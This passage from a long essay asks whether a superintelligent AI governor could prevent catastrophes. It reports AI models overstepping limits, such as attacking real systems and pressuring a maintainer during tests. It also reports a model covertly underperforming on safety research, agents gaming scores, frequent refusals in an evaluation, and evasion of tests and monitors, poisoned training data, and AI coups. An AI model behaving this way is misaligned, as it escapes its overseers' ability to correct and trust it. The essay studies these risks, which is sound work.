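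Another exchange under *Singletons Rule OK* shows why a balance of power is not enough. Yudkowsky had imagined a sadist torturing captive minds in a distant solar system, and a reader answered that a hundred neighbours could force him to stop by pointing giant lasers at him. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know what the sadist was doing.

A group making a pathogen in a private laboratory would be just as hard to detect, and retaliation after its release would save nobody. The AIs would therefore have to watch each other and everyone else about as closely as a single governor would. Sharing power among them would make abuse by one ruler less likely, but it would not reduce the surveillance needed.

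### Whether an agent with unlimited power can avoid ruling

A superintelligence with full authority might be less alarming if it could protect people without ruling them. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008) debated whether this was possible in *Total Tech Wars* and the posts that followed it. Hanson described Yudkowsky's plan as creating "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky answered that the AI should work out what humanity would value after reflection, rather than be given its programmers' political or moral opinions. He hoped that the AI would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and finally vanish, but he did not think programmers should build in that preference either.

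Hanson replied that choosing a procedure for working out humanity's values is still a choice, and that many people would see the attempt to put such an AI in control as an act of war.

About two weeks into the debate, in a post called *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson to imagine being given unlimited power and to say what he could do with it that would not amount to taking over the world. Doing nothing would also be a choice, because the sick people he could have cured would stay sick. Yudkowsky thought that anyone afraid of destroying the world would be right to do nothing, and that murderers would still be responsible for their murders. But he believed that there were better uses for the power.

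Yudkowsky also argued that unlimited power takes away a ruler's usual excuses for oppression. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow does not need to crush enemies or monitor people in case they rebel, so one who does so anyway is simply a tyrant.

Hanson replied with a story about a dozen people standing around a ring that would make its owner all-powerful. If they could not agree and somebody else was about to take the ring, he would take it himself, provided he thought he would use it better. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him first. Once he had the ring, he would seek advice and think very carefully before doing anything. Yudkowsky called this something of an evasion. Hanson answered that he could not know his conclusions before he had thought it through.

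The governor in this argument is not quite omnipotent, so it could honestly say that it had to watch everyone because it might otherwise miss an attack. It would be harder to justify allowing an ordinary murder that it had seen coming and could easily have prevented. An agent with so much power can leave people free to run their own lives, but it can't avoid deciding which harms to permit. A human ruler with the same power would face the same decisions, so this isn't an argument for or against an AI.

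### What an AI would add

The clearest advantage of an AI is that it could examine what billions of people do every day, which no human staff could. If it did most of the sorting, fewer insiders would have access to dangerous secrets. It could also respond to an alert within seconds, although a police unit or robot would still have to reach the person making the weapon. A sufficiently intelligent AI might also recognize a weapon that no human expert had thought of.

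The best reason to let an AI rule rather than merely assist is that its goals could stay constant. Suppose that every generation of human rulers has a 10 percent chance of turning into a tyranny. The chance of avoiding tyranny is about 43 percent over 200 years, or eight generations, and 1.5 percent over 1,000 years. An AI whose goals never changed would have to be made good only once, so it could offer better odds in the long run even if its makers were more likely to fail than succeed.

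The same constancy makes lock-in more likely if the AI's goals are bad, whereas human tyrants die and their successors are sometimes milder. Human officers make more mistakes, but their mistakes vary from person to person, while copies of one AI would share the same weaknesses. An attacker who found a way past one copy could therefore get past all of them.

An AI governor would also leave some human weaknesses in place, but in its makers. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that general AI could give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control it. The makers could secretly program the governor to obey only them. Goertzel thought they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected such an override might capture and torture them for the password. But once the override worked, the strongest police force in the world would protect them.

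Goertzel also recommends an open, international and democratic development process. This is a better safeguard, but it requires cooperation between states, and a premise of the argument for a governor is that such cooperation will fail. If states could cooperate well enough to build a trustworthy AI ruler, they might also be able to run a human authority with AI tools.

The claim that only a friendly AI could govern is therefore too strong. A governor would almost certainly need AI to watch for attacks, but people could still decide what to forbid and when to use force. Such a government would not be safe forever and might miss a completely new weapon. The case for an AI ruler is much stronger if the goal is permanent protection against every possible technology than if it is to get through the next century.

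The case for an AI governor would also be stronger if attackers had a superintelligence, since human officers with narrow AI could not keep up with it. But preventing people from building one may be easier than watching every kitchen. Turchin and colleagues counted only around 200 computer chip factories worldwide, each costing billions of dollars, and human inspectors could monitor those. They warn, however, that the chips already in use might be enough to build a superintelligence.

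## Testing whether an AI governor would be benevolent

The makers of an AI governor would have to choose its goals and then check that the AI they had built really had them. They might choose good goals but build an AI that only appeared to share them, or they might choose disastrous goals and build an AI that sincerely pursued them.

### Rules, obedience and learning from behaviour

Goertzel gave his Nanny a list of fixed goals. Such rules are easy to publish and debate, and outsiders can often see when a ruler breaks one. But no author can foresee everything a powerful ruler might do to follow them. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government mobilized the Chinese population to kill sparrows because they ate grain. Sparrows also ate insects that destroyed crops, and the campaign contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The government took sparrows off its list of pests in 1960,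 but a governor bound to a fixed rule might have kept killing them.

Suppose the governor must minimize the number of people who could make a pandemic pathogen. It could close vaccine laboratories and university biology departments, which would leave everyone more exposed to natural disease. If its makers also told it to protect people from natural disease, they would have to decide how much of one risk it should accept to reduce the other. A flat ban on killing would also be unsafe, because it would stop the governor from shooting someone about to release a plague.

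The makers could instead build the governor to obey them, so that they could correct its mistakes. The outcome would then depend on the makers and on whoever inherited their authority. Even well-meaning people can give terrible orders if they don't understand how the AI will carry them out. For example, a committee might order the governor to end biological terrorism permanently and learn only afterwards that this meant confining every trained virologist.

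An AI can also favour its makers without being told to. Qureshi describes research by Owain Evans, who studies how AI models generalize from their training. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, its maker, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. A governor with such a bias might apply it, without telling anyone, in every dispute that involved its makers.

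Stuart Russell has proposed that an AI should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their choices. Its designers would not have to specify the goal in advance, but choices are an imperfect guide to what people want. For example, a smoker may want to quit and still smoke. Choices would be a worse guide under a governor that watched everyone, because people who know a ruler is watching tend to do what they think will please it.

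### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky didn't want an AI's goals to depend on its programmers' foresight or morals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He illustrated this with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would give him box B.

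Under this proposal, usually called CEV, the AI would model what each person would want with more knowledge and more time to reflect. It would then act on the wishes that these better-informed versions of people shared. Yudkowsky thought blocking an action should require less agreement than approving one, which would make the AI cautious. CEV might work well for the governor's central task, because nearly everyone would presumably still object to plagues after learning more. But that agreement doesn't settle how many innocent people the governor may detain to prevent one.

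Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation. People's considered wishes might conflict on most things, or depend on the order in which they learned the facts. Someone who reads one school of philosophers first may end up with different convictions from someone who starts with its opponents. The programmers would have to decide whether to include infants, future generations or animals, and each decision could change the result.

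Even a working version of CEV would be very hard to check. Imagine that a CEV governor announces that better-informed people would want to end livestock farming, and closes every farm. It might be right about what people would want, or it might have made an error, in which case the farmers would be right to resist. People could not easily tell which, because CEV is supposed to reach conclusions that they do not yet hold. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could preview the outcome and veto it, but the judge would have to assess a world worked out by a far more intelligent mind.

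### Why passing tests proves little

Developers cannot write any of these goals directly into today's leading AI systems. They train a neural network until it behaves as they intend, which they call aligning it, and then look for exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of Claude 4 used ordinary chat. That was enough for chatbots but not for models that could use software tools and act on their own. Gaining power over the world would be a much larger change than gaining access to tools.

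An AI that wanted power for a bad purpose would have good reason to behave well until it had that power. Suppose its makers think there is a 50 percent chance that a candidate is bad. A good candidate passes every test, while a bad one recognizes nine tests in ten, behaves well in those and fails the rest. The chance that the candidate is bad falls to about 26 percent after ten passes and to about half a percent after 50.

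This calculation assumes that each test gives a bad candidate a new chance to fail. If half of all bad candidates could recognize and pass every test, the chance that a candidate with a perfect record was bad would never fall below one in three, however many tests it passed. A bad superintelligence would probably be one of these. It might not need to recognize tests, since it could behave well whenever it saw any chance that people could still stop it.

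An AI with nothing to hide could still go wrong once it ruled, because it would face choices it had never faced before. No test can give a candidate irreversible command of the world's police and armies, because doing so would make it the governor. Its makers could put it in charge of a simulated world, but an AI able to detect every plot on Earth might well realize that the world was simulated.

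Even realistic tests can miss rare failures. As a statistical rule of thumb, n tests without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. A million faultless tests would be consistent with three failures per million decisions. At that rate, a governor that assessed 8.2 billion people once a day could make almost 25,000 serious mistakes a day.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

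In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

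In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies rated 79 percent of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1 percent that way.

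In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Although Anthropic had trained the models and could read their written reasoning, it misjudged their motives at first.

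The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

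Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI with simulated tools. They stopped the transcript just before the attack and edited the summary that the model used to keep track of its work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the attack. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds once about four edits had been made, but when allowed to continue with all 16, it still attacked every time.

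Anthropic ran replays of its own incident too. The table compares what Mythos 5 did after different additions to the transcripts.

| Replay by | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Technical signs that the network was real, just before it settled on its plan | Acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, roughly as often as without them |
| Anthropic | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
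| Anthropic | A reminder of what was in bounds, immediately before its next step | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Anthropic | The same reminder, three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | All 16 pieces of information about the maintainer | Attacked in every run |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | The same information and an explicit instruction not to attack | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |

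Mythos 5 could often say that an action was wrong and then take it anyway, so interviewing a candidate governor would be a poor way to predict its conduct. Anthropic found that the model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its operators would not read the answer (27 percent versus 13 percent).

Explicit instructions worked much better than evidence, which is reassuring for people who use such models under supervision. Instructions would help less with a governor, because it would have to notice that a suspect was innocent when no human knew enough to tell it.

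Newer models did better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Python incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The gap was larger in Anthropic's later replay of the AISI incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. But Järviniemi and colleagues, who used a different set-up, found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked despite saying that doing so would harm real people. These rates depend heavily on where a replay starts and what the model has already done.

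Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the seven. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have improved partly because it was more aware that it might be under test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the comparison. Good results become harder to interpret as models get better at recognizing tests.

Tests can also exaggerate danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 AISI report that criticized many tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and inviting overblown conclusions. The 2026 replays are less open to this criticism because they start from things models had done, change one part of the situation and compare the results. Their main limits are that simulated tools cannot fully reproduce the original conditions and that AI models did much of the grading.

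None of this shows that a superintelligence would want to rule badly. The models pursued their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals or attempts to hide their actions. A much more intelligent AI might not make the same mistake about what was real.

The fault is still worrying in a governor because even one without malice could have it. A governor determined to prevent plagues might treat an innocent scientist's explanation as a cover story, much as Mythos 5 treated signs of a real network as evidence of a realistic simulation. Standard checks can also miss a serious fault. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as these incidents showed.

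### Whether training can be trusted

The makers might hope to avoid relying on tests by controlling the AI's training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested one such safeguard, a monitor resembling the ones Anthropic uses to screen its own data. They asked Claude to produce training examples that would pass the monitor but misalign a small research model. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded given enough attempts.

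The experiment shows that the makers of a governor could screen all its training data, find nothing wrong and still end up with a bad ruler. The makers would have to worry about sabotage by an insider, or by an AI that helped to write the data. The experiment doesn't show how often harmful data gets through by accident, because the researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided and never deployed the resulting models, and the monitor is only one of several defences.

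It is also hard to predict how training an AI in one kind of behaviour will affect its other behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Evans and his colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model became immoral in general and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Yudkowsky and others saw some hope in this, because a few good habits might spread widely too, and developers would then not have to teach an AI every good behaviour separately.

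A later result complicates that hope. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as the ordinary model unless a grader was visible. Its bad behavior was largely limited to one kind of situation, and good behavior could be limited in the same way. An AI that had learned to behave well when tested might pass every test without trying to deceive anyone, yet behave differently once it governed.

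### Using AI to check AI

Optimists reply that the examiners will improve too. People could check an AI that is only slightly more capable than the systems they already trust, and that AI could then help check its successor. By the time anyone built a superintelligence, its examiner would be nearly as intelligent.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence so far for this view. The researchers gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce one fault at a time in small, openly available models. The ten faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's false belief. The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

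For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers also proposed ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' methods reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

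One of their experiments comes closer to the optimists' plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The trained model scored 65 percent on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A slightly weaker AI can therefore help align a stronger one, at least on faults that people have already identified and measured.

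That last condition is a serious limit for a governor. Chen and colleagues gave an earlier version of the paper a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but they acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also acknowledge that agents have nothing to aim at when a fault is too new or rare to have a test. A ruler's refusal to give up power after a century would be a fault of that kind.

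AI has also helped to detect bad models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditor examine five models. The auditors identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so the audit was much easier than it would be for a superintelligence trying to pass.

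The plan also leads to a regress, because each AI examiner needs an examiner of its own. If each of ten generations had a 95 percent chance of passing good values on to the next, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 60 percent. Errors need not accumulate, since a more intelligent examiner might catch ordinary mistakes that an earlier one missed. But it is less likely to catch a fault if it has the same fault as the candidate or is too easily persuaded by it. One of Anthropic's new monitors, itself an AI, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

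An AI examiner might also do poor work without anyone noticing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four models, though refusals were frequent. In later tests, UK AISI could not rule out that models behaved differently because they detected that they were being evaluated.

OpenAI has since found a more worrying pattern in GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On otherwise matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the required items when the work looked like safety research, and about 16 percent when it looked like research on making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behavior as misalignment in the sessions where researchers first noticed it. An OpenAI researcher said that there was no evidence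 of a deliberate strategy, and that the model might find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. Even so, an AI examiner with this habit would underperform on safety research, the work people most need it to do.

Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these attempts, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, and none of the paper's reported results came from cheating. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

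Human outsiders can check this testing only if developers give them access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's August report for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. A newer agreement, initially for eight weeks, gives METR much wider access, including to staff and transcripts, to investigate the four incidents.

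Mathematical proof might offer a way out of the regress. If an AI examiner could prove that a governor would always be benevolent, a small, well-understood program could check the proof line by line, and people could accept the result without trusting the examiner. But the proof would need an exact definition of benevolence and a reliable description of the world in which the governor would act, and nobody has written either.

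## Putting a governor in place without a war or a coup

Even if an AI governor's makers had good reason to trust it, other governments would have to let it take power. Most would have seen little of the evidence that it was trustworthy. Some would object even if they believed the evidence, because a benevolent governor would still end their independence.

Forethought describes two ways that very fast technological and economic growth could lead to a global government. The major powers could agree to create one, or a single country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined. A company with the best AI might also take power before any state did. Or people might hand one decision after another to machines until the machines governed, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

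### A treaty among the great powers

Governments seriously discussed something similar in 1946, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs. A group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own or control uranium mines and all plants able to make bomb material. The group didn't trust inspection alone, because the same plants could supply power stations or weapons. It also wanted to spread the plants among many countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

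Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no state could block with its Security Council veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and working out the controls afterward. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

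Each side's timetable would have left the other exposed. Under the American timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb work while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet timetable required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building some. Stalin had already ordered a crash bomb programme in 1945, so he might have rejected any version. The failure shows how much can go wrong before an international authority has any power, though it doesn't prove that every such treaty must fail.

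The transition to a governor would be harder because a state that regretted admitting the governor could do nothing about it. The governor has to be able to defeat any rival, whereas under the atomic plan, a state that changed its mind could have seized the plants on its own soil.

At a minimum, every state strong enough to defeat the governor or shut it out would have to agree. Today that would probably include all nine states with nuclear weapons. Suppose each government were willing to sign in nine years out of ten, independently of the others. All nine would be willing together in only about 39 percent of years. If each were willing in seven years out of ten, the figure would fall to 4 percent.

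If only some states joined the treaty, they would accept the governor's surveillance without getting its protection. Attackers could work in the countries outside it, and those countries could build their own superintelligence. The members might then try to force the others to join, which would mean the war the treaty was supposed to avoid.

Current proposals are much more modest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief researcher Jakub Pachocki want an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Even that is contentious. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* describes doubts that an American slowdown would be credible if China did not accept similar limits, and notes that President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".

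### Acting before the danger is visible

People would be most willing to accept a governor after a few cities had been destroyed, but by then it might be too late to build one. Bostrom points out that a system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable. An international agreement could take decades, since someone has to explain why it is needed, answer objections and negotiate the details. Some countries may also change their minds while others are still being persuaded.

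The time available could be much shorter, and Bostrom adds that it could even be negative, meaning that the protection would have to be in place before everyone could see the danger. This could happen if the evidence left room for denial, or if explaining the danger would spread it. A government that learned of a simple way to make a plague could not safely publish the method to convince sceptics, so the system might have to exist while most people saw no reason for it.

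Bostrom's historical evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He concedes that a greater danger might have produced more will to act, though he would not want civilization to depend on it. The comparison is also imperfect because each superpower believed its weapons protected it from the other, while a terrorist's ability to make a plague protects no government.

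Bostrom also argues that starting early could reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism, because a careful, well-intentioned surveillance project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. But an aspiring dictator could make the same argument. Without a visible danger to judge the project against, the public would find it hard to tell a well-intentioned project from a dictator's.

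An early agreement might be easier in one respect. Forethought expects that some solutions, including agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives, will be feasible only if people work on them before progress accelerates. A government that doesn't know whether it will win the AI race has reason to want protection for the losers, but it may lose interest once it is clearly ahead. The best time to negotiate fair terms may therefore be early, when the public sees the least need for a governor.

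### One state's dominance

A state that became strong enough could install a governor without a treaty. It would need the consent of only its own leaders and armed forces. Bostrom's hypothesis allows for this route.

Forethought uses a simple example to show how a small lead could become dominance. Suppose growth itself keeps speeding up, so that the size of an economy after time t is e^(t²), where e is about 2.72. A second country follows exactly the same path but is one unit of time ahead. The ratio between the two economies is then:

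e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader starts out 2.7 times as large. After one unit of time it is about 20 times as large, and after two units about 150 times. Under ordinary exponential growth, where the economy is e^t, the ratio would stay at 2.7. The example isn't a forecast, and the unit could be a year or a decade. It shows why a rival might act early, since it would fall further behind the longer it waited.

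### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict what rivals would do. They call their prediction Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. If a state tries to gain lasting dominance through AI, others sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could do so in several increasingly serious ways:

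1. They spy on the project's staff, devices and buildings.
2. They sabotage it secretly, for example by having an insider corrupt the training data.
3. They openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. They attack the data centres or power plants physically.
5. They widen the conflict to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival controls it, since the rival could either lose control and endanger everyone or keep control and dictate to everyone else. They also think that a state could not protect such a project. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and saboteurs could still get in.

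Building a benevolent governor would be the kind of project that MAIM is meant to stop. Rivals could not verify that the governor was benevolent, and a would-be conqueror would make the same promises. The rivals would also know that they could resist only before it started work.

A state building the governor would have reason to hide the project and to rush it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that competition could lead officials to accept a greater than 10 percent chance of losing control. For comparison, they recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A government racing to finish its governor before a rival's missiles arrived would be tempted to cut safety tests short.

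Partial success could be dangerous too. In one of the paper's scenarios, the United States runs a project to build superintelligence like a secret weapons program. It stays ahead of China and keeps control of its AI, but never reaches superintelligence. The balance of power barely changes, yet China regards the attempt as a severe escalation. The United States would have increased the risk of war without gaining a governor.

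In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that MAIM is already the default. He argues that it works only if each power believes that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, will try to stop it from building one, and will either succeed or start a total war. Superintelligence is harder to define and recognize than an atomic bomb, so governments might miss the critical moment or prefer to ignore it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

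The historical record is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never attacked. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the states most likely to lead in AI have them.

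Mowshowitz also questions what sabotage would achieve. Developers keep backups, and human saboteurs may become less useful as AI takes over more of the work. If each successful operation set a project back three months, rivals would have to succeed four times a year to keep it from advancing. Missile strikes might stop it for longer, but he thinks they would probably lead to full-scale war.

His criticism doesn't make it safer to install a governor by force. If sabotage is unreliable, a state may gamble that it can finish in time, and its rivals may respond late and with much greater violence. Mowshowitz says a central way the scheme could fail is that one side makes a real threat and the other doesn't believe it.

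To prevent such misjudgments, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states spell out how they would respond to a threatening project, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to distinguish ordinary AI services from bids for dominance. They also suggest a joint off-switch. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, but ending it peacefully would take verification and agreement, so states would again face most of the difficulties of a treaty.

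### One company's lead

A company would need the consent of even fewer people than a state would, perhaps only its executives and the staff who controlled its most powerful systems. But its government could stop it by seizing its data centres or arresting its managers, chip makers could refuse to supply it, and foreign states could sabotage it as they would a government project.

A company with a long enough lead might overcome those obstacles. Forethought suggests that a company at the technological frontier might build an automated army from scratch very quickly. It could also claim scarce minerals, or build solar farms at sea or in space, before others realized how valuable they were. A company that got only halfway might be strong enough to defy its government but not to protect the world. That would probably lead to civil conflict or to a government takeover, which would turn the project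 into one state's bid for dominance.

The company or state that builds the governor might also keep it for itself. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey them. Bostrom notes that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Forethought warns that AI soldiers and officials designed for total loyalty would remove this check. A coup could then come from insiders who had planted hidden instructions, hackers who had taken over an automated army, or elected leaders who no longer wanted to leave office.

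In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought identified three main risk factors: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group's exclusive access to the most useful capabilities.

A governor project could easily put the best AI in the hands of a few people, give that AI command of overwhelming force, and give an insider a strong motive to hide a secret loyalty in the system. Whoever captured the governor could use it to stay in power for an extremely long time.

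To prevent any one group from gaining so much power, Forethought recommends distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. These safeguards conflict with the governor's need to stay ahead of every rival. The governor's builders could share power among several countries during construction, but they would have to end that arrangement when the governor took over, because anyone able to overrule it could also keep it switched off.

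### A gradual handover

An AI could come to govern without seizing power if people handed it over. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how this could happen in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives his own views rather than the company's. He imagines a firm whose AI does research, negotiates contracts, allocates capital and runs factories better than people can. If human managers only slow the AI down, the firm's owners have a strong incentive to let it decide. Competition then pushes other firms to do the same, until people no longer direct the economy.

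Ball opposes this outcome but thinks many people in the AI industry expect it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying they share an intuition "that it is inevitable", rather than a belief that it is good.

Government could change in a similar way. In a podcast that Qureshi introduces, Hadshar argues that an elite with vast AI workforces might gain extreme power without a coup. Checks and balances developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed. A court that needs a year to rule may have little effect on a ministry whose AI makes thousands of decisions an hour.

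Such a handover would need no treaty or vote, because each manager or minister would decide for one office at a time. A government could stop it by requiring people to approve important decisions, but might then fall behind countries that did not. The fear of falling behind could keep the handover going even if most people disliked it.

This is the most peaceful way to transfer power to machines, but it might not produce a governor. Thousands of companies and ministries would use different AI systems for different purposes, and none would have authority to search a laboratory in another country. People could lose much of their control over society and still be exposed to engineered plagues.

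### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems rather than fight to keep control. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

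Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

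Rival executives had already criticized the idea of a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* adds that he considered a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch".

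Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his post at length. He wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He said he also opposed any AI company seizing power, even to give it to an AI. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where letting AI do more could save many lives.

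Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products, as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Axios stood by its original story. The Straits Times observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The three men's stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, since all of them reject handing society over to AI. This is weak evidence that no leading company plans to install a governor, because a company with such a plan would have good reason to deny it.

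Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is also hard to apply to preventing mass destruction. Checking DNA orders for dangerous viruses is a safety-critical task, while an AI that chose whose home to search in every country would be governing. Developers could get from the first to the second by small extensions, defending each as a way to save lives. Amodei left little room for a governor in principle. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and a governor would offer security in return.

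## Keeping the power to correct or remove the governor

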